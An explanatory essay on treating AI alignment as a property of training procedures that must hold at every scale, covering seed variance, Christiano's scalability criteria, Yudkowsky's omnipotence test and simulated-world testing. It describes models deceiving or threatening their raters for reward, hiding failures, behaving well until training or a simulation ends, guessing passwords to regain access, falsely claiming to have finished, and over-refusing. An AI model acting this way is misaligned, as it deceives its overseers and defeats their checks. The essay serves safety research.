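# Alignment as a property of training procedures that must hold at every scale

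## Training procedures, trained models and what "aligned" can describe

AI alignment is the field that tries to get artificial intelligence systems to act as the people who run them intend. In everyday use, "aligned" describes a finished system. For example, a company might call a chatbot aligned after testing it and seeing that it follows instructions and deceives nobody. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit he founded, developed a competing use in which the word applies first to the training method. A method counts as aligned only if the systems it produces behave well however capable they become, even if the unknown facts about how neural networks learn turn out to be unfavorable.

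### How developers make a model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual training sequence. Developers set the parameters at random, then run the network over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. This stage, called pretraining, lowers the sum of −log p(s | c) over the whole text, where p(s | c) is the probability that the network gives to token s after context c.

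Pretraining produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, describes the base model as having a lot of knowledge but being almost useless at following instructions. A user who types a question may get back more questions in the same style, because that is one plausible continuation of the text.

Post-training makes the base model usable. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, breaks into three steps. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers. Next they have it write several answers to one request, ask people to rank them, and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.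 Written out, that last step makes the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

as large as possible. Here x is a request, y the model's answer and r the reward model's score; π is the model in training, π₀ the model it started from, and β sets the price of drift.

When a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, that program can supply the reward. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers then often skip the preference step. Either way, rewards can reinforce only attempts that the model makes during training.

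A *training procedure* is everything that turns computing power into a model: the code, the data, the feedback and the developers' checks. A *trained model* is one system that a run of the procedure produced. One trained model can have two commercial names. The American company Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two products share identical parameters and differ in the safeguards around them. One run also produces many intermediate versions, or snapshots, and developers mostly report tests of the last one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions an intermediate snapshot that accidentally lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

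*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that production teams keep revising their preference data, safety policies and reward models, which makes post-training more of a continuing process than a fixed algorithm. One can count the team's way of revising as part of the training procedure, or treat every revision as a new procedure. The first choice lets us speak of "the same procedure" over several years, but it makes the procedure much harder to write down, and so makes claims about it harder to check.

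### One recipe, different models

A fixed training recipe does not determine a single model. A random seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the data, and a different seed leads to a different network. Researchers tend to forget this when they compare recipes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that researchers who report that "recipe A scored higher than recipe B" assume, without saying so, that running A twice would give the same score. The paper varied only the seed and found that the spread in scores was roughly twice the error bar researchers usually quote.

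*PolyPythias* (2025) collected fifty pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, and found that training mostly took the same course, apart from some outlier runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked more closely at five of the seeds. They measured the gap between two runs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their next-token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The gap shrank while the networks learned plain word frequencies. It widened sharply once they began to use context, even though every network was still getting better at prediction, and then slowly narrowed. It narrowed faster for larger networks, while the smallest networks finished about as far apart as they had begun.

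That result gives some support for treating a training recipe as having a single character, since increasing model size seems to make the runs more alike. The support is limited because networks of 410 million parameters are much smaller than commercial ones. The runs also finished further apart on infrequent words than they had started, so agreement on ordinary text can hide disagreement on unusual text. Safety training does not remove the variation either. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that models from separate pretraining runs on the same data are vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks, the prompts that people write to get round a model's refusals.

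Running a training procedure at a larger scale changes more than using a different random seed does. *Scale* means how capable the systems built with a procedure are, whether the gains come from computing power, data or better algorithms. A company that runs its procedure with ten times the computing power usually trains a new, bigger network from random values, so the new model does not automatically inherit the old one's motives.

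### What it means for a model to be aligned

The definition of alignment used here concerns an AI's motives. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. ARC calls the same property "intent alignment" in an overview of its research.

The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned. An aligned system can also misread an instruction, miss a bad side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Better information would make such a system more useful without making it more aligned.

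Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise, and the word "trying" is a large part of the problem. Developers cannot simply infer a network's aims from the objective they trained it on. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but hardly anyone tries to maximise it. A developer who knows every detail of the training procedure therefore still does not know what the resulting model is trying to do. The question may have no answer for the least capable systems. Christiano doubts that it means much to ask whether an assistant is aligned with a person it cannot recognise or communicate with.

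Most of the worry in this literature is about *egregious misalignment*, a narrower and much worse condition in which a model strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* lists ordinary bad behaviour that falls well short of this, including overselling, playing down problems, and stopping early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks. A person can accept every item on that list and still think that no current model is egregiously misaligned. The two conditions call for different evidence because people can catch sloppy work by inspecting it, but a competent deceiver tries to keep inspection from revealing the deception.

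### Three models from one recipe

Suppose a company sells a programming assistant. Its small model completes single functions. A year later, the company uses the same training procedure with ten times the computing power to produce a medium model, which writes whole programs in an afternoon. Staff test both models before release and monitor them for months afterwards. Both do what users ask, report their failures and accept correction. The company now plans a training run with a hundred times the original computing power, and expects the resulting large model to manage projects for weeks and write more code than the staff can read.

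"The medium model is aligned" is a claim about one existing system, which the staff can examine, though the claim may still be hard to establish. "The recipe is aligned" is a claim about every model the recipe would produce, including the large model, which does not exist yet, and bigger models that the company may never build. If T(n, r) is the model the company gets by running the recipe at scale n with random seed r, the first claim is about a single value of T and the second is about all of its values.

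The good record of the small and medium models fits at least two accounts of what the training procedure does, and these accounts predict different behaviour from the large model. The procedure may instil honesty. Or it may instil a drive to please the people who rate the answers, in which case the small and medium models were honest only because the raters could catch any lie these models were able to tell.

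Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) uses evidence from earlier models to draw conclusions about the company's development pipeline, and then about a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The update argues that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were too poor at concealment to hide coherent harmful goals across heavy use. If they had been pursuing such goals, Anthropic would expect to have seen warning signs, and it saw none. It concludes that the pipeline tends to produce models without such goals, at least when they resemble past models. But Mythos Preview was a larger advance over Opus 4.6 than earlier releases were over their predecessors, so Anthropic gave the argument less weight than before, while still counting it as some evidence.

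That discount seems right, because the argument's first premise is that the models could not hide much. This premise depends on the models being weak, and greater capability would make it false. Anthropic considers the possibility that a model might decide it must not get caught and do nothing noticeable for many months. The company thinks this is very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, partly because it would expect intermediate failures to show up first.

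Verdicts on single models also change from one release to the next. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. In September Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic presented as its most capable model at the time, did slightly worse than Opus 5 on the audit's measure of overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5. Audits can also miss problems. After a set of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment of that severity. The small and medium models at the programmers' company may likewise have behaved somewhat worse than its staff know.

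### What the training data leave open

The two accounts of the recipe could both survive because training checks a model only on the training data. Suppose the data are three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all of them, and so does the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), since the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. Any measure of error on these points therefore gives the same result for both. But at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9, and at x = 10 they give 10 and 730. More data would rule out this curve, but infinitely many others pass through any finite set of points.

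For the programmers' company, the data points are requests and ratings. The rules "be honest" and "say whatever the raters will accept" give the same answers wherever the raters can see the truth, but different answers on projects too long for anyone to read. ARC uses "alignment robustness" to mean staying aligned on inputs unlike those in training. Its standard example of a failure is a model that reasons about its own training objective and stops being aligned when it detects signs that training is over.

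Alignment can fail without any plotting. Anthropic's risk update describes "proxy misalignment", in which each training example looks harmless by itself but the collection trains the wrong behaviour. Reviewing the examples one at a time would therefore not reveal the problem. Too many refusals in the training data, for example, can produce a model that refuses harmless requests. More speculatively, a model rewarded for long-range planning might generalise to seeking power, even if developers only rewarded benign results.

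Networks often do well on text they were not trained on, which suggests that training does not pick at random among the functions that fit the data. Something in the learning method favours some functions over others. This tendency is usually called inductive bias, and the word "bias" causes a good deal of confusion in this subject.

### Three meanings of "inductive"

*Inductive bias* is a learning method's tendency to prefer some models over others that fit the training data equally well. A method with a strong preference for straight lines will return y = x from the three points above, and one that favours wavy curves may not. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asks how a training procedure can guarantee that its model will really be trying to accomplish the objective that developers set. For one of the proposals, his answer relies on inductive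 biases that might happen to work against models that only appear aligned, but researchers do not understand these biases very well.

*Mathematical induction* is a way to prove that a statement holds for every positive whole number. One proves it for 1, then proves that whenever it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Despite its name, the method is deductive, and if both parts are correct there are no exceptions. To use it, the company would have to prove that the small model is aligned, and that an aligned model at any level lets the company make an aligned one at the next, perhaps by helping the staff check the new model's work. The good behaviour of the small and medium models is evidence about the starting point, but it does not prove the general step, which has to cover levels that nobody has reached.

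Philosophers ordinarily use "induction" to mean *generalising from observed cases*. For example, the small and medium models behaved well, so the large one probably will too. Anthropic's argument about Mythos Preview is of this kind. Such an argument can at best show that its conclusion is probable, and its strength depends on how closely the new case resembles the old ones. Unlike the other two models, the company's large model could produce work that the staff cannot check, and the two accounts of the recipe disagree about that kind of work.

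## The definition and where it came from

Christiano set out the idea in *Scalable AI control*, an essay on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI safety. At the time, he used "AI control" to mean the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. He described the problem as a gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can pursue other values. For example, a gap could open if developers become very good at building systems that maximise an explicit reward, but human values prove hard to express as a reward.

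No such gap seemed to exist when Christiano wrote, so it was unclear what researchers could usefully test. He proposed that they work on *scalable* techniques, meaning ones that keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. This excludes techniques that will eventually break down and techniques that need "continuous innovation in order to keep pace with AI capabilities". Under this definition, a method that a company has to repair before every release is not scalable, even if the company never ships a dangerous model.

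### The reward button and the imitation driver

Christiano gives two examples of techniques that do not scale. In the first, a developer starts with a reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a reward signal, and gives the user a button that controls the signal. The user asks for something and presses the button when the result is good. With luck, the program learns to interpret and satisfy requests. Christiano thought this would be fine for the weak systems of the time.

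The problem gets worse as the learner improves. Suppose the learner becomes a world-class party planner. The user can no longer judge its plans well, so the user presses the button for the plan that looks best, which may not produce the best party. The learner also values the user's satisfaction only as a way to get the reward signal, so once it can deceive, manipulate or threaten the user into pressing the button, it has a reason to do so. If the learner's own income depended on a party's profits, it would put its full skill into the planning. It therefore serves its user less well than it could serve simpler aims, and the difference grows with its ability. The same worry applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model takes the place of the button.

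The second example is a self-driving car. An expert drives while the developer records the sensor readings and the expert's actions. The developer then trains a model to predict what the expert would do, and the car does what the model predicts. Christiano assumes for the sake of argument that the car drives acceptably. However good the learning becomes, the car will never drive much better than a person. People take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, even when they expect the car in front to brake, and a perfect imitator copies the delay. At 30 metres per second, a car travels nine metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. A system that directly pursued the goals of driving (avoiding crashes, riding smoothly and arriving soon) could brake at once.

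The imitation driver never becomes dangerous, but it falls behind, because better learning only makes it a more exact copy of a human driver while cars built in other ways keep improving. This counts as a failure of alignment because people who want better driving will switch to one of the other methods, and the safety of the imitation method will no longer protect them.

### The omnipotence test

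Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a related and harsher test in 2016. In Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, he asks programmers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome by choosing it. If the AI would then do something terrible, only its limited knowledge or power had prevented it from doing so before. Yudkowsky counts that as a bug, however unlikely the AI is to become so powerful. He compares it to NASA discovering that a rocket's software would crash and make its engines explode if four planets lined up. The engineers would conclude that the program handles some general case wrongly, even if they expected no such line-up for a hundred years.

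The test helps find hidden assumptions about what an AI cannot do. Suppose programmers plan to watch for unexpected gains in the AI's power and press a pause button when they see one. The plan works only if no gain comes faster than a person can react. Yudkowsky would have the AI itself detect any new capability and pause until a programmer approves its use. He still recommends barriers, such as a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, in case an AI that should not want to contact the outside world starts wanting to. But he treats them as a second line of defence and would design the AI as if they were all going to fail.

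Yudkowsky's test applies to one AI, and Christiano's criterion to a technique for making AIs. Yudkowsky's test also doesn't require the AI to be useful, so an AI that suspends itself whenever something odd happens can pass.

In a comment on the Arbital page, Christiano noted that an AI system may consist of many interacting parts, and that the world may contain many AI systems. He asked whether the test requires everything to stay safe even if one part becomes omniscient and the others do not. He thought this would be a nice property but an ambitious one, and he was not convinced that it mattered much. He did not expect massive differences in power to arise in normal operation without the AI systems that design new AI systems noticing. He anticipated the objection that if a design fails when the difference is large enough, there is little reason to trust that the real difference will be small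 enough. He did not find this compelling where designers can say fairly precisely how small the difference must be.

Yudkowsky answered that the test does go that far. He argued that if a system becomes unsafe when part A gets much smarter than part B, its designers should have made it detect this and limit A, or shut down safely. He asked Christiano what mechanism would keep such a lopsided system safe. Another commenter thought Christiano had meant only that the situation was unlikely, not that it would be safe.

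The disagreement matters for ordinary training methods. If a language model improves much more than its reward model, it may find bad answers that still score well. In Christiano's view, safety then depends on how unequally the parts will grow, while in Yudkowsky's it depends on a detector that compares them. Comparing two parts is probably easier than judging everything the stronger one does, but the stronger part may outgrow the detector too.

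### Secure, competitive and scalable

In February 2017, Christiano named three properties he wanted alignment techniques to have, which together come close to the full standard. He said he would rather people argue against the strong forms of these demands than quietly accept milder ones.

A technique is *secure* if it works even when the facts about the world are as unfavorable as possible. Christiano hoped that AI systems would never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. This is a narrower standard than performing well in the worst case, which he did not expect of them. He argued that showing a system meets this narrower standard takes analysis as well as experiments.

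A technique is *competitive* if it reduces performance only a little and needs few extra resources. Christiano points out that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead. A "training procedure" that ignores its computing budget and always returns an empty spreadsheet produces harmless systems at every scale, no matter how neural networks behave. If the definition didn't require competitiveness, this procedure would count as aligned.

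Christiano also gave a more exact target, that the share of resources spent on alignment should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. If a developer has resources R and must spend A(R) on alignment, including the extra resources needed to run the system, then A(R)/R should approach zero. With A(R) = √R, for example, the share is 1% when R is 10,000 and 0.01% when R is 100 million. A constant share of 1% would miss this target, although Christiano had said in the earlier Arbital essay that it would seem great. In practice, a developer could probably accept either.

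Human values may be harder to serve than other values, in which case even a perfect technique would seem to leave a gap in measured performance. Christiano solves this by comparing systems on intermediate goals that are useful for almost any values, such as staying physically secure.

In 2017, Christiano called a technique *scalable* if it stays just as effective when the underlying learning methods become much more powerful. He thought this requirement probably rules out every approach in which people write the reward function by hand. Such a function only approximates what people want, and a sophisticated enough agent is likely to fail where the two differ, unless the function becomes more sophisticated too. He admitted that no technique may be able to meet all three demands, but thought researchers should keep trying until they find a fundamental obstacle.

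### The standard as a formula

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky wrote the standard as a formula in these texts. One way to reconstruct it is to call a training procedure T aligned if, for every scale s in S and every w in W,

Pr[T(s, r, w) is well-behaved] ≥ 1 − δ.

S is the set of scales, W is the set of plausible ways that learning might work, and δ is a small tolerance. The probability is taken over the random seed r. "Well-behaved" means at least that the model is free of egregious misalignment. Competitiveness adds a second condition, that at every scale the model must be nearly as capable as the best one that any method could produce with the same resources. The reward button fails the first condition when the scale s is large. The imitation driver meets the first condition but fails the second.

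Each part of the formula can be weakened. Replacing "every scale" with "every scale up to some limit" gives a guarantee that holds only up to that limit. That may be enough for a company that will stop there, but the company has to be able to tell when it has reached the limit.

The set W contains rival accounts of what training does. For the company that sells programming assistants, one member of W is that the recipe instils honesty, and another is that it instils a drive to please raters. Weakening "every plausible w" to an average over W would hide whether training again could fix a failure. Suppose there are ten equally likely accounts, and a procedure always works under nine and always fails under the tenth. Its average success rate is 90%, the same as for a procedure that fails on one seed in ten. A company with an unlucky seed can train again, if it can recognise the bad model. But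 if the tenth account is true, every run fails at every company that uses the procedure, and training again doesn't help. This is a good reason to keep the seeds and the unknown facts separate in the formula.

The definition includes the tolerance δ because a guarantee for every possible seed is probably impossible. Even if δ is only 1%, the chance that 100 independent runs all turn out well can be as low as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A procedure for use at many scales therefore needs a tolerance that shrinks with each run. If the first run fails with probability at most δ/2, the second at most δ/4, the third at most δ/8 and so on, then the chance that any run ever fails is at most δ. A much weaker condition would require only that *some* seed gives a well-behaved model, but developers would then need a reliable test for bad models to find that seed.

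### One procedure, or a new one each time

The order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" changes what the definition means. The standard requires that *there is one procedure that works at every scale*. This is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that *at every scale there is some procedure that works*, which allows a different procedure at each scale. Similarly, it is true that for every whole number there is a larger one, but false that there is a whole number larger than all of them.

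The weaker claim is that some training procedure works at each scale, even if it has to be a new one each time. The programmers' company could find that the recipe for its medium model fails for the large one, invent a better recipe, and then do the same again for the next model. But a suitable recipe could exist without anyone finding it in time for the training run.

The order also matters for the unknown facts about learning. If researchers could discover which w is true before choosing a procedure, they would only need a procedure for each w. A single procedure that works for every w is much harder to achieve, and a developer needs one only if the discovery may come too late.

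The definition must also require that developers can describe the procedure in full before they reach the scales it is supposed to cover. Without this requirement, a different procedure for each scale would count as one procedure that works at every scale. Suppose T₁ works at scale 1, T₂ works at scale 2, and so on, and define T* as "at scale s, run Tₛ". T* is a single procedure that works at every scale, but nobody can write it down, because it is an endless list of procedures that people have mostly not invented yet.

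Christiano's question "Scalable with how much work?" is about how much adaptation this permits. Very few algorithms carry over to a radically different setting without changes, so he accepts changes that are small or predictable, such as a constant amount of work for each new problem. He objects when scaling up requires insights nobody has had yet, an unknown and possibly large amount of extra work, or work that is large compared with all AI research. A company can therefore keep revising its training procedure and still meet the standard, as long as it can say in advance how it will make the revisions and roughly how much work they will take.

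In 2017 Christiano applied the same thought to the hope that alignment will get easier once developers have more computing power. People who expect this should at least be able to explain how the extra computing power will help. He argued that a precise enough explanation is itself a scalable proposal, though perhaps one that involves continuing human effort. The same applies to a company that promises to fix problems as they come up. Unless it can write down a procedure for fixing them that others can examine, it is relying on future inventions.

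### What counts as a scale

Christiano also asked, "Scaling to handle what?" He said that AI is not moving steadily along a single spectrum of capability, so a technique can only scale to handle some particular kind of progress. In the formula, he started S with simple kinds that people can foresee: faster computers, better optimisation methods, and richer classes of models that are easier to optimise. Researchers could later expand S to include methods that are still impractical, then specific future capabilities, and perhaps eventually developments that nobody anticipated.

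For reinforcement learning, Christiano described a limiting case, a system that chooses whichever output gets the most reward. There is reason to doubt a technique that would fail with such a system. Anyone who uses this case is assuming that reinforcement learning will remain a dominant method and that nobody will get better at designing rewards. Christiano thought the first assumption plausible but unlikely, and the second implausible. The first has held up better than he expected, since reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training language models.

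Christiano did not mean either assumption as a forecast. He guessed that doing nothing special about AI control would scale to the progress that actually occurs. He compared himself to an engineer working on the safety of next year's car. That engineer would be missing the point if he said that no work is needed because the finished car will surely have every reasonable precaution. S therefore includes paths of progress that Christiano did not expect.

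Recent disclosures show that computing power does not work as a measure of scale, though the company uses it when it plans runs with ten and a hundred times the original amount. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

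Data can have the same effect. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. At that budget, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The test questions were fairly easy and the models were tiny by commercial standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models. Still, a developer could have made much more capable models over those years without using more computing power.

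Another candidate is pretraining loss, the quantity that pretraining lowers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is another form of the same measurement. If the average loss per token is L, using natural logarithms, the perplexity is e to the power L. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

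Loss reflects better data and algorithms in pretraining but, as Kaplan points out, not the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, and the index scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences between models mean little. Loss can also improve without a matching gain in capability. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, while measured capabilities had not improved correspondingly faster.

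There may be no good single measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability lacks an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. This makes it hard to say whether a new model was a large or small improvement. It matters less for the definition of an aligned training procedure, because a claim about *every* scale doesn't depend on how far apart the scales are.

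The weaker guarantee, which holds only up to a limit, is more vulnerable because the limit has to be stated in some unit. A guarantee of safety "up to 10²⁶ operations" would have covered most of the Claude models of 2026, and would keep covering new models as better algorithms made them more capable and riskier within the same limit. A limit on loss has a similar weakness. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's warning that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, with new risks for alignment. More reinforcement learning makes a model better at getting reward, which is the kind of progress that breaks the reward button. The company's recipe could keep working with ten times more pretraining, but fail on a model of the same size after ten times more reinforcement learning.

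## How the alignment of a procedure bears on the alignment of its models

An aligned training procedure, as defined above, produces a well-behaved model with probability at least 1 − δ at every scale it covers. Suppose the company that sells programming assistants has such a procedure, with δ at 1%, and runs it once to make its large model. Before testing the model, the staff can be 99% confident that it is well-behaved.

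That confidence depends on the company taking whatever model the run produces. If it trains 100 models and keeps the one that writes the most impressive programs, there may well be a bad one among the 100. Bad models may also impress people more, for instance by hiding their failures, and then the company will probably pick a bad model whenever there is one. The selection is then part of the training procedure, and the company needs a guarantee that covers both.

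### Good models from bad procedures, and bad models from good ones

A procedure and the model it produces can each be good or bad, in any combination. An aligned procedure will usually produce a well-behaved model, and a procedure like Christiano's reward button will produce a badly behaved one if the learner is capable enough to manipulate its user. Cases where only one of the two is good cause more confusion.

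An aligned procedure can still produce a misaligned model, within the tolerance δ. Suppose the company's recipe instils honesty on 99 seeds out of 100. On the remaining seed, the network learns to hide failed tests because of the order in which the data happen to arrive, and later training never removes the habit. The company could draw that seed. *PolyPythias* found some outliers among its fifty runs, so it is plausible that a sound recipe would occasionally produce an odd run, although those outliers differed in how training went, not in anything like honesty. One misaligned model therefore doesn't refute the claim that the procedure is aligned, but two in a row nearly would, since the chance of that is at most 1 in 10,000 if the runs are independent.

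A bad procedure can produce a good model if the random seed is lucky. Suppose half of all seeds lead to an honest model and half to one that says whatever the raters will accept, and a company happens to get an honest one. It can safely keep selling copies of this model, because they all have the same parameters. But if it trains a replacement from scratch next year with a new seed, that model has only a 50% chance of being honest.

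A bad procedure may produce well-behaved small models every time, without any luck, if it goes wrong only with very capable models. The company's small and medium models may have come from such a procedure.

### Which notion is more basic

A model's alignment is more basic than a procedure's, in the sense that an aligned procedure is defined in terms of well-behaved models and not the other way around.

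Process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, has the same structure. It holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. The theory therefore defines reliability in terms of truth, and justification in terms of reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who justifiably believes two things that together imply a third, but comes to believe the third by wishful thinking. His new belief may well be true, but it isn't justified. A model's good behaviour is like the truth of a belief, and the developers' right to trust the model is like justification. If a company gets a good model through a lucky seed, its training procedure doesn't give it the right to trust that model.

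A procedure is aligned if its models are aligned, but knowledge of the procedure can also be evidence about a model. Similarly, a thermometer is accurate if its readings match the temperature, but when a furnace is too hot for any other instrument to check a reading, the best evidence for it is knowledge of how the thermometer was made. The staff are in a similar position with the large model, which will write more code than they can read. They can still study the procedure's code, analyse it mathematically, or look at other models it has produced. If those models are all smaller, though, they may not show whether the procedure is aligned at the large model's scale, just as checking a thermometer at lower temperatures may not show whether it is accurate in the furnace.

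### What a model's origin adds to an inspection

If inspection can make mistakes, a model's origin gives the staff evidence about the model beyond what they learn by inspecting it. This holds even though two networks with identical parameters behave alike in the same circumstances, whatever their histories.

Suppose an inspection passes every good model and 10% of bad ones. One company's training procedure produces a bad model 1% of the time, and another's 50% of the time. Each company trains one model, and both models pass. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the first company's model is bad is 0.001/0.991, or about 0.1%. For the second company it is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The second company's risk is about ninety times the first's, even though both models passed the same inspection. Companies that approve models one at a time therefore still have a reason to consider the procedure that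 produced each one.

The origin also affects how much a pass means. If the second company discards any model that fails and trains another from a new seed, a pass still leaves a 9% risk. But if it uses the inspection results as a training signal, it may teach bad models to pass. If half of all models are still bad and 90% of those now pass, the risk after a pass is 47%, so the company has learned almost nothing from the inspection. The staff can't detect this from the pass, and perhaps not from the finished weights either, which is one argument for watching a network while it trains.

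Even after a perfect inspection of a model, the training procedure that produced it would still matter to the developer, because a reliable procedure is likely to produce a good model next time too. Reliabilists face a similar objection about the origins of beliefs, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as "the value problem": if a belief is already true, it is hard to see what a reliable origin adds to it.

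### Testing a procedure in simulated worlds

If a procedure can be better evidence than an inspection, developers need some way to test procedures. Adam Kalai (2025) proposed one in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, a talk he gave as a safety researcher at OpenAI. He uses "process" to mean the code that people write to produce a trained model, as opposed to the model's weights, and he compares this code to DNA.

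The developer runs this code in many simulated worlds, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated inhabitants. Each run therefore produces a different model, which then acts in its world. A small program checks whether the model has failed. It could test whether somebody used the model to destroy everyone, or whether the model took control or treated people unfairly. Kalai sees this as a way to make a principle such as "don't kill everyone" concrete enough to test. Developers can also run a simulation longer to see long-term consequences that would be too dangerous to wait for in reality.

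If a process fails in a fraction ε of worlds, and the developer draws n worlds independently, the process passes all of them with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 300 worlds therefore has fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 worlds, and evidence that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

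The 5% is the chance that a process with a 1% failure rate would pass, not the chance that a process that has passed fails 1% of the time. If the company tries 20 processes that all fail 1% of the time, each on 300 fresh worlds, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The company also can't excuse a single failure as a fluke. A process with a 1% failure rate has a 20% chance of failing at most once in 300 worlds, so the company needs about 473 worlds to allow one failure and keep that chance at 5%.

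Kalai said he loosely based the idea on a paper from 2021, when he worked at Microsoft Research, but he didn't name it. It was probably *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, by Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020), which dblp lists under a conference held in April 2021. In one of the paper's examples, a program learns to recognise road signs from pictures taken in Florida, Wyoming and Alabama, and then has to work in other states. Garg and colleagues assume that the states are random draws from some distribution. They call a learner successful if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its average error across that distribution is within ε of the best available classifier's.

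One of the paper's proofs takes a single picture from each state. Since these pictures are independent draws, ordinary learning theory applies to them. Similarly, Kalai's proposal counts a whole simulated world as one data point, however long it runs. The main difference is that the developer in the road sign example carries a trained classifier over to a new place, while in Kalai's proposal the developer carries over only the code, which trains a new model in each world.

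### Whether the real world resembles the simulated ones

The guarantee covers new worlds drawn from the same distribution, so it applies to the real world only if the real world is a plausible draw from that distribution. The developer has to find such a distribution. Kalai acknowledges this, but argues that a broad range of simulations is at least better than one detailed simulation, which provides no guarantee if it is wrong.

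That seems right, but 300 worlds that one team designed can all leave out the same thing. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran an evolutionary search for a circuit that would oscillate, and it found one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. No number of tests on simulated circuit boards would have revealed this possibility if the simulations left out the fact that circuit tracks can carry radio signals. Garg and colleagues accept a similar limit in their own setting, pointing out that nobody should expect an algorithm to recognise a yield sign if it has never seen one or anything like one.

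A capable model might also notice that it is in a simulation and behave well until it gets out. Developers can make the simulation harder to detect by keeping all mention of simulations and machine learning out of the training data. But then they can't use ordinary internet text, and may have to simulate people living and writing for many years to get enough data.

The programs that check for failure can be wrong too. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, another proposal for measuring alignment in simulated worlds, has the inhabitants do part of the judging. At the end, the developer takes the other agents out of the simulation, including the dead ones, and lets them choose which world to be resurrected into. The developer then doesn't have to list every kind of failure in advance, although a clever enough AI might fool the inhabitants just as it might fool human raters.

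Even if the real world were a fair draw, 300 passes would not show that a procedure meets the full standard. The failure rate is an average over worlds, so a procedure with a low rate can still fail every time in some rare kind of world. The result also applies only to the scale of the test, so training 300 small models would not test the company's recipe for the large model. For that, the company would have to train 300 large models, when it was planning to train one. Kalai says his proposal is expensive and that making it practical will take more work on efficiency.

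### Training stories

Kalai's test treats the procedure as a black box, but developers can also argue from how the procedure works. Hubinger proposed that anyone who trains a model should first write a *training story*, an account of what model they expect to get and why. The story's *training goal* describes how the desired model works inside and explains why any model of that kind would be safe and good at its task. Its *training rationale* explains why training will produce such a model.

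In Hubinger's example of a training story, the goal is a network that recognises pictures of cats using the same sort of visual cues as people do. The story should also describe an unsafe result, such as an agent that values classifying cats for its own sake. Experiments can show that a training story is false. There is evidence that image networks rely on different cues from people, so the story about cats was at least partly wrong.

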